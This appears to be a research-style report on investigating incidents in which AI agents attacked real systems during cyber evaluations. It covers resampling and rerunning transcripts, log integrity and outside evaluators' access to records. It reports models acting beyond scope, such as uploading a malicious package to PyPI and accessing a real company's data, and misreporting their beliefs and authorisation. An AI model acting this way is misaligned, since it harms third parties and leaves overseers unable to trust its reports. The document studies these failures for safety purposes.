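Some experimental evidence supports this. Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai and colleagues, who introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The first result is expected, because the chain covers whatever the harness writes. The second is encouraging but comes from a small test. A log that missed one in ten such faults would still catch all 28 about 5% of the time.

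A second log is of little use unless somebody compares it with the first in both directions. If the firewall recorded a connection that has no matching action in the transcript, the transcript may be missing some activity, or a background process may have made the connection. If the transcript contains a successful connection that the firewall did not record, either the entry is false or the traffic took another route. The comparison cannot reveal an event that both logs missed, so the two should not depend on the same machine or credentials.

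Zhao has not tested the method but proposes planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. Evaluators could run a simpler test before each exercise by sending 100 labelled requests from the sandbox and counting how many appear in each log. If all 100 appear, the loss rate for that kind of traffic is probably below 3%. An agent trying to avoid the log may still find a route the test requests did not take.

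## Rerunning and resampling recorded sessions

Even a complete and unaltered record covers only one course of events. It can show that an agent attacked a company, but not how often the agent would do so again or whether it would have stopped if it had read something different. To find out, investigators have to run the model again, either from the start of the task (a rerun) or from a chosen point in the transcript (resampling). Anthropic resampled three of its incident transcripts and rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation, and the results led it to change its explanation of what went wrong.

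### Why the same prompt can give a different run

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible token, and the serving software usually picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Two runs with the same prompt can therefore differ from the first sentence onward. Evaluators can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

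Greedy decoding can still give different results, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first and then adding 100 gives 101. Model servers process several requests in a batch, and the order of addition can depend on the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting tiny differences can change the chosen token when the two best scores are nearly equal. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers this a main reason why hosted models give varying answers, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026).

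*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with one prompt and the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The researchers ran the prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, with greedy decoding each time. The batch of 8 diverged from the prompt-alone output at token 58, while the other three batches matched the prompt-alone output. A test with one prompt shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does.

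Hardware can also affect the results of a rerun. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Accuracy varied between the combinations, more for reasoning models than for others. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly eliminated the variation.

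Fixing the random seed (the number that determines the random choices) does not guarantee identical output from a hosted model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports on thousands of completions requested from OpenAI's API with fixed seeds. There were few differences, mostly at a small number of token positions.

Rare differences still matter in long agent runs. Anthropic's internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens deliberating about whether the internet it had reached was real. If numerical noise changes one token in 100,000 on average, the chance of at least one change during that deliberation is about 39% (1 − e⁻⁰·⁵). Over a million tokens, a change is practically certain. The change may only replace a word with a synonym, or it may lead to a different command, whose output becomes part of the input for every later step.

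*Stochastic CHAOS* reports that some serving systems can produce identical output however requests are batched. This works only if the input is identical, and an agent's input includes tool results, so a new timestamp or process number in a command's output changes the input.

Larger changes come from outside the model. A provider may replace the model version, and even the same open-weight model can perform differently at two providers because their prompt templates or serving software differ. Timing can also change the task. The internal research model's target was set to run for 24 hours, and the model started looking elsewhere after the environment shut the target down. A rerun in which the model found the flag in 20 hours would never reach that point. The live internet changes as well. Mythos 5 registered on PyPI through a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. If PyPI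 has since blocked that provider, the same plan would now fail at that step.

### When does a rerun reproduce a finding?

Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of its runs, and an evaluator has recorded one success. A single rerun will fail 70% of the time, so one failure gives little reason to doubt the record. Ten independent reruns will include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

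Ten reruns still give only a rough estimate of the rate. The most likely result is three successes, for which the 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 reruns, the interval narrows to 22% to 40%. Two laboratories with equally capable agents can therefore get different results by chance. For example, one might get three successes in ten runs while the other gets none in ten. If equally capable agents succeed three times in total across those twenty runs, all three successes will fall in the same laboratory about 21% of the time.

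What counts as reproducing a finding depends on the claim. For a claim that an agent can solve a task, one more success is enough if someone has checked it for cheating. Failures can only put an upper limit on the success rate, which is probably below 3/n if n reruns all fail. A claim that the agent succeeds 30% of the time needs enough reruns to distinguish 30% from other plausible rates. For a claim about a cause, such as a misleading prompt, evaluators have to change the supposed cause and compare the rates.

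Reruns cannot disprove a claim about a particular event. For example, a hundred harmless reruns would not show that an agent didn't break into a company's server in April. The relevant evidence is the transcript and the company's logs.

Fully deterministic reruns would help an engineer find a bug, but they can't help estimate a rate, because ten identical runs contain no more information than one.

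### What to save for each method

The items below extend the earlier requirements for replays and reruns, and add those for resampling.

| Method | What evaluators need | What they still cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The same model version and serving software; numerical precision, temperature and reasoning effort; prompts, harness commit and image digests; budgets, safeguards and shutdown times; results of all earlier runs | The first run's random choices and batches; outside websites as they were; a model that the provider has deleted |
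| Replay | Every command with its timing, including those from background scripts; snapshots of the attacking and victim machines; saved replies from outside servers | Expired passwords and session tokens; the reactions of live services and people; what the model would have done after a different result |
| Resampling | The model and its settings; the exact input at the chosen turn, including reasoning and tool descriptions; a snapshot of the sandbox at that turn, or a simulator for later tool results | Real results of commands the original agent never ran; reasoning that the provider withheld; outside systems as they were at that turn |

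For resampling, the exact input is the text after any compaction. The harness compacted Mythos 5's history at about actions 870 and 1,690. Anthropic paused the transcript at different points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged a real-world impact fell to near zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second.

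Outside testers cannot edit reasoning that they receive only in encrypted form.

### Changing the evidence that Mythos 5 saw

During its attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet was simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, Anthropic edited the transcript, restarted the model from the edited version, and used an AI grader to check whether the model still took the harmful action. When a test continued for several turns, another Claude model simulated the results of the tool calls.

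The researchers started from either action 58, when Mythos 5 was exploring the network and had done no harm, or action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. They altered the preceding tool result, or added a new one, to include signs of either a real system or a simulation, such as genuine or fake certificate details. They then let the model continue for five turns.

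At action 67, signs of a real system raised the share of resamples in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of resamples, whichever evidence it saw. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of resamples, and the evidence again had no clear effect.

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. The belief still had some influence. In another test, the researchers added a line to the tool result stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. No resample uploaded the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it. The model seems to have gone ahead unless it was certain the target was real, which is reckless even if its doubts were sincere.

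The researchers also tested whether the model continued partly because it had already started, by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder came immediately before the model's next action, the model stopped in 90% of resamples. When three of the model's turns separated the reminder from that action, it stopped in 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This suggests that a rule at the start of a prompt may have little effect hundreds of actions later.

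The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions. In a separate test from action 67 that covered only the next turn, Mythos 5 proceeded about 77% of the time, compared with about 45% in the first experiment, which counted something different. Anthropic could not manually check all the AI graders' decisions, and it does not report the number of resamples for most conditions. It also warns that a resampled model may misbehave partly because the transcript already contains harmful behaviour.

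### The same evidence out of context

Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet at all. The researchers showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly identified such evidence in only three cases, which Anthropic gives as about 1%. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%. (Three cases would be only 0.2% of the run's 1,881 actions, so the percentages presumably refer to a subset of fewer than 300.)

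Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, but this does not prove that its reasoning was biased. The separate instances had to answer a direct question, whereas the original had a task to finish. They also had not read the prompt, which said that there was no internet access. A human player who had read it might reasonably discount a realistic website too. A useful control would be to present outputs from a simulated network to the model in the same way. If it judged most of those to be real, the 79% would be much weaker evidence that it could recognise the signs.

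The comparison is fairer for the internal research model, because Anthropic looked only at the period when the model was testing whether the internet was real. Separate instances judged 66% of this evidence to be real, compared with 31% for the model in the original run. The original mistake was not a one-time result, since the model concluded that the internet was simulated in 75% of resamples of its deliberation.

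### Adding authorisation clues for Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company, so doubts about whether it was in a simulation could not explain its attack. It seemed to assume the company was part of the exercise. The researchers compared the original transcript with three edited versions.

| Version of the transcript | Only read from the real site | Wrote data, tried to bypass a login, or scanned |
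|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| With a domain registration record of a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| With a banner from the site forbidding access | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| With a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made little difference, as Anthropic had expected. The banner reduced total contact with the site from about 69% to 23%. These percentages are all consistent with 48 resamples per version. If there were 48 and they were independent, the 95% intervals are about 55–80% without the banner and 13–37% with it. The intervals do not overlap, so the banner's effect is probably real.

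This result supports the model's stated reason better than the Mythos 5 experiment does. Opus 4.7 said it had permission, and evidence against that permission changed its behaviour. But it had never checked whether it had permission, and it questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of resamples of the key moments.

### Was the internal model's decision to stop typical?

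The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for "cautious optimism". It said the three incidents fitted a pattern of more advanced models behaving better, but it wanted more tests before drawing that conclusion.

In later tests, the researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten actions. It stopped again in only 5.5% of resamples. An investigator who ran ten resamples would have a 57% chance of seeing no stops (0.945¹⁰) and might wrongly conclude that the original stop was impossible.

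The model could still have stopped later. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, independently of the others, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If instead a resample that continued past one warning tended to continue past the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which of these is closer to the truth.

The researchers also changed the company's name to a fictional one, and the model never stopped. In other tests, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time when they wrote that the target was real, never when they wrote that it was simulated, and 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral opening. The 100% result shows that the model could act on a conclusion supplied in its own reasoning, but not how much real evidence it would need to reach that conclusion itself.

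The instructions also affected the model's behavior. In one condition, the researchers told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then always ended the task within four turns of discovering that its target was down. Such an instruction is easy to add and would probably have prevented the attack in this case.

### Rebuilding the attack in simulation

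Resampling starts with a transcript in which the model has already moved towards an attack. To measure how often models would reach that point from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated CTF with an automated auditor, an AI system that creates a scenario and plays the people and computers in it. The only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person, or breaking into another organisation's system.

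| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

The phrase "150 runs" in Anthropic's account could mean 150 per model or 150 in total, but the percentages fit 150 per model. Fifty runs each for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could not give 31%, and an even split among all eight models could not give 82%. With 150 runs per model, the 95% intervals are about 75–87% for Mythos 5 and 24–39% for Opus 5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

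Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 are clearly better than Mythos 5 on this test but no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the results do not show steady progress from one generation to the next.

These rates do not predict how often the models would attack real companies, because the auditor actively tries to make a model misbehave and nobody knows how often an impossible task with ambiguous permission occurs in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic admits that some of the simulated people's messages may read as if an AI wrote them. A model that notices this and attacks a fake server might not attack a real one, but it has shown that it is willing to act on its own judgement that a target is fake, and that judgement was wrong in the real incidents.

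In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models, including Mythos 5, attacked the simulated site. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating attacked it in 38% of runs. Mythos 5's high rate in the CTF therefore depended partly on the scenario.

### From operational failure to misalignment

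In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought a misconfigured environment had led the models to false beliefs, and they had then done roughly what the task asked. Anthropic already thought Mythos 5 had gone too far in publishing its package, and planned more training on this, but it accepted the model's statements about its beliefs.

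On August 31, Anthropic said it was still conducting an in-depth analysis. In September, it concluded that the models had also shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task despite possible harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

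Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, and nothing in the experiments contradicts this. But a configuration error cannot explain why different models behaved so differently at the same points in the transcripts. When the researchers restarted other models from action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to continue every time and Mythos 5.1 declined about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. These tests covered only one turn and gave each model a history it had not written, so they are weak evidence of what the newer models would do in a full run.

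In a training experiment, Anthropic started from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training and made a version with more of the environments it had left out of the final model, including ones that rewarded a model for accepting failure on an impossible task. In simulated tests, this version averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 10 is the most biased, and the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. The scores came from an AI grader, but they suggest that training affected the behaviour. Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

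Recklessness is the better supported of the two kinds of misalignment. Mythos 5 kept acting even when it said the target might be real, and Opus 4.7 did not check for permission before attacking a company it knew was real. Biased reasoning is harder to test because it is a claim about why a model reached a conclusion. The internal research model judged differently in and out of context, which is reasonable evidence of biased reasoning. For Mythos 5, it is harder to separate the effect of the misleading prompt from that of the bias.

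### Chain of thought as testimony

The same transcripts supported both diagnoses, so investigators need a way to decide how far to trust a model's reasoning. A model's admissions are usually better evidence than its excuses. At action 82, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and was not acceptable, which is good evidence that it understood the possible harm. In the same passage, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. That conclusion is weaker evidence of its motive, because it allowed the model to continue.

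The absence of a stated doubt in a model's reasoning is even weaker evidence, because models do not always write down what influences them. Anthropic looked for unspoken doubts with experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%) the tools found an internal signal that it was real. The tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

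Questioning the model after a session is of limited help. When researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged that they might 13% of the time, or 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had authorisation, but when researchers then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none. This reversal could mean that the model had first assumed authorisation without good reason, or that the second question suggested the expected answer.

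Stated intentions can be just as unreliable. In 225 of 300 responses, the internal research model said it would not take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 210 of these, it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated.

Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than resampling, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This makes sense for working out what a model was trying to do at each step, but comparing edited transcripts gives better evidence of whether a stated reason affected the behaviour. Investigators can treat the reasons a model gives as claims to test. Testing supported Opus 4.7's stated reasoning but mostly did not support Mythos 5's.

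### A model that investigators could not query

The outside investigators could not make this comparison for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The model was internal to OpenAI, which had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted research access. According to Wijk and colleagues, the company said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not ask the model questions or restart it with different evidence.

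Without access to the model, the investigators were limited in what they could establish about the agents' motives. They had concluded that most agents were trying to understand the scorer. With access, they could have tested this by restarting agents from just before those agents joined the attack and telling some of them that the scorer checked only the flag, not the transcript. If most of those agents had then submitted their calculated flags and left Hugging Face alone, the conclusion would have had much stronger support. The investigators could also have tested the competing explanation by telling other agents that Hugging Face held no solutions to their tasks.

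The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the attacking agents. Resampling its transcripts could have tested the same ideas on a smaller scale, but the results might not have applied to the internal model. A realistic test would also need a simulated message board, since the agents were responding to messages from hundreds of other agents.

OpenAI had good reason to restrict a model that had attacked another company, but resampling requires neither internet access nor a working command shell. Another model can supply the tool results, as in Anthropic's experiments. OpenAI says it encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so it may still be able to run such a test on an isolated machine if it kept the decryption key.

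## What outside investigators are allowed to see

The deactivated model was one of several things the outside investigators at OpenAI could not examine or could not describe in print. An outsider needs the records behind a company's account of an incident to check it, but a complete record of a cyber run may contain material that would be harmful if made public.

### What makes the records sensitive

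| Material | Example from the 2026 incidents | When the reason for secrecy weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits | The malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated data | After the owner has fixed the flaw |
| Credentials | Hugging Face users' credentials, which an agent found online | After the users have replaced them |
| Victims' data | User data that Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded from a real company | Only if the people concerned agree |
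| Benchmark answers | The agents' method of calculating any ExploitGym flag | After evaluators stop using the benchmark |
| Reasoning text | The raw chain of thought of OpenAI's internal model | When the developer decides that it has no commercial value |

Most of this secrecy protects people other than the developer, but withholding a model's reasoning text mainly protects the developer, since a competitor could study the text for clues about training or use it to train another model. An outsider who sees only a gap in a document can't easily tell whom it protects.

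Sharing records with a few trusted evaluators is safer than publishing them, but still carries some risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that transcripts of internal tests can reveal weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. They think companies can probably control these risks with measures that other industries use, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts, and logs of who opened which file. Attackers may also target the evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents that year, including the theft of a key for running public models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

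### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI reached an agreement with METR and Redwood Research on July 29, eight days after it disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face attack. The plan allowed three researchers two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the datasets and later to give them a fuller set of transcripts. METR took no payment, although OpenAI supplied the API credits for the analysis.

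The agreement covered June 26 to July 13 and seven questions. Wijk and colleagues were to establish which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble those in a post METR had published on July 28 about how outsiders could investigate a model's tendencies after an incident.

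The agreement left out three topics from that post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. These topics matter most for predicting what OpenAI's next model will do. For example, one researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from strangers on the message board. The investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

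OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were also out of scope, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The public must therefore rely on OpenAI's own account of much of what its staff knew in June and why they let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI seems to have been generous within the agreed scope. The investigators spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI supplied additional datasets several times. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They could also use the message board to check independently how complete the transcripts were, which outside investigators will not always be able to do.

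OpenAI's cyber filters interfered with the analysis until the company let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. OpenAI also raised their processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one pass through them would have taken about 2 hours and 40 minutes at the original limit and 16 minutes at the final one. Faster passes let investigators ask more questions during a two-day visit.

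Working on site made later checks difficult. The investigators added one anecdote after leaving and could not confirm whether the agent in it had carried out a planned experiment. They also realised too late that they had not collected many similar passages of reasoning on another point.

### Thirty excerpts from 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let the investigators describe the general scope and terms of their work but could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI had over 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, or about one for every 43 transcripts. The investigators paraphrased other excerpts and marked the phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. They left out one passage because they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase.

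Paraphrasing involves interpretation, and here the interpretation was often in dispute. A reader who suspects that agents sought stolen solutions more than information about the scorer can check the thirty excerpts, but must rely on the investigators' interpretation of the rest.

OpenAI also removed details of transcript length, the container resets, and how it had trained and used the internal model. According to a statement at the start of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This helps readers see roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

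Wijk and colleagues consider the access very valuable and call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. They admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stand by their substantive claims, and much of the report is unflattering to OpenAI, so there is little reason to think they suppressed a major finding. But the report's emphasis calls for more caution than its facts. This conflict of interest will recur as long as investigators need the company's permission to return.

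OpenAI's own report gave outsiders less raw material than Hugging Face's account, which includes code and evidence from its systems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI's 37-page report omits the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. It also contains no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference in August, only a hypothetical example.

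The outside investigators published many real messages, but they too only summarised the prompt. They say the prompt clearly told agents to use one specified software flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. ExploitGym provides standard prompts that a company may change, so an outsider can't assume the agents read the published wording. Anthropic's incidents show why the exact wording matters, since its prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access. OpenAI did not respond to Forlini's question about the prompt.

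### Anthropic publishes a transcript

Anthropic released the transcript of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the company had said in July that it would publish a lightly redacted version within a week. Anthropic's September assessment presents the release as new, so publication seems to have taken longer than that.

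With the transcript, anyone can check Anthropic's quotations in context and count how often the model called the internet simulated. Researchers can also run their own monitors on it and compare the results with Anthropic's. If they disagree with Anthropic's view that the model's reasoning was biased, they can use the transcript as evidence. Readers of the thirty OpenAI excerpts can check much less.

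The released transcript covers only one of the seven affected runs. Anthropic considers that run the most worrying, so the company probably didn't pick it to look good, but it may not be representative of the others. Outsiders also have to trust that the redactions hide nothing important. They can't use the transcript to check Anthropic's statement that a scan of 481 million transcripts found no other serious incidents.

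METR may be able to check more of this. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This access lets METR look for a wider pattern, which the OpenAI agreement ruled out.

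In October, Anthropic expanded METR's access again, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

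These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published proposals for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Most evaluators will get less access than METR. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access and chooses the evaluators in each. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. The highest tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

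Even METR is not allowed to see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could matter a good deal after an intrusion, because the best evidence of who knew about a warning, and when, may be privileged if lawyers direct the company's internal inquiry.

### How companies have used their redaction rights

METR had apparently published nothing from its investigation of the Anthropic incidents by early November. It did publish other work on Anthropic, which shows how redaction rights operate in practice.

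The most extensive example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the study is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it.

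METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that a lot is missing.

According to one published estimate, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can see the estimate and its uncertainty, but they can't fully reproduce it because the study used models that Anthropic has not released. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions a more serious limitation, since another expert might have interpreted it differently.

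Anthropic says it removed the material because it could help other developers move faster. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible and both favor redaction, so an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic would have published if safety were its only concern. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

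Still, the arrangement did not prevent criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the risk report. According to KSL, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", which would have been hard to discover from that version alone.

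METR worked under stricter terms when it reviewed another part of the same risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, explain that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. Anthropic did neither, but knowing about a veto may still influence reviewers as they write. The METR reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not the records behind it. METR (2026) had done a similar review in March, when it read an unredacted report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on the redactions in the public version.

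| Engagement | What the investigators could examine | Company's power over publication | How the company used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, August | About 1,300 transcripts; nine OpenAI researchers; six days | Redaction of non-public information | Limited raw reasoning to 30 excerpts; removed some training and technical details |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and unlimited redaction | No redactions |
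| Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data and interviews; about 11 weeks | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's four incidents, under way | Transcripts from the incidents and beyond; staff free to share confidential information | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question | Not yet known |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review whose investigators had the least access. It redacted a great deal from the study whose investigators had much more access, probably because that study contained far more information that Anthropic wanted to protect.

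### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for comparing such arrangements. Each level combines access to the model with information about it, and they treat time separately. At AL1, evaluators can send prompts to the model and read its output, but they learn little more than what the company asserts about its own tests. At AL2, they can also see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave each token, and they learn how the company ran its tests. AL3 adds full access to the internals and comprehensive information, including transcripts of the company's red-team exercises.

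The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities before a model's release, and the OpenAI investigation does not fit any of them. The investigators had internal transcripts of the kind AL3 allows, but they could not prompt the main attacking model, although even AL1 allows prompting. They had only six days. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had just a week.

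Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another, and that extensive information is worth less to evaluators who have little time. The Hugging Face case supports both points, because transcripts could not make up for the missing model and the investigators lacked the time to check their AI agents' work in detail.

An agreement for investigating an incident would therefore need terms that these levels lack, requiring the company to preserve a working copy of the model, provide network and server logs as well as transcripts, and let investigators compare them with the victim's records.

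### Ways to let outsiders verify more

| Arrangement | What outsiders can verify | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full access on site | Investigators can read passages in context, request more data and question staff | Investigators trust the company's logs and searches; the public trusts the investigators |
| Redacted public transcript | Anyone can check quotations, counts and the order of events, and propose another reading | The hidden text, the choice of run, and the accuracy of the original record |
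| Digests published before disclosure | A file supplied later is the one the company held on that date | Whether the record was accurate and complete by then |
| Third-party custody | Later investigators receive the same record as earlier ones, even if the company has deleted its copy | The custodian's security and independence; whether the company deposited everything |

Digests could help investigators detect selective disclosure. If OpenAI had published a digest of every ExploitGym transcript on July 21, the investigators who arrived on July 29 could have picked entries at random, asked for those transcripts and compared the digests. If OpenAI had been unable or unwilling to produce 5% of the files, a random sample of 60 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The investigators would not have needed OpenAI's keyword search to choose their first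 transcripts, but this test would not have detected transcripts missing from the list.

A digest of the whole file is no use to someone who has only a redacted copy, because removing text changes the digest. The company could instead publish a digest for each entry in the transcript. Readers could then verify every visible entry and count the hidden ones. But if a hidden entry is short, such as a four-digit code, anyone can compute the digests of all 10,000 possible codes and find the match. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to each entry before computing the digest, and reveal that value only when it reveals the entry.

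Storing a copy of the record with a third party would protect it if the company later lost it, deleted it or stopped cooperating. If the copy were encrypted and the company kept the key, the company could still refuse access but could not secretly replace the record. If the third party also held the key, it could open the record for a court or a second team of investigators, but thieves would have more reason to target it. Splitting the key between two organisations, so that neither could open the record alone, would reduce this risk.

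The custody agreement could also set dates for reconsidering each redaction. An exploit or password in the Hugging Face transcripts may be harmless within a year if the owners have fixed the flaw and changed the password. The custodian could then release those passages while keeping the victims' personal data sealed.
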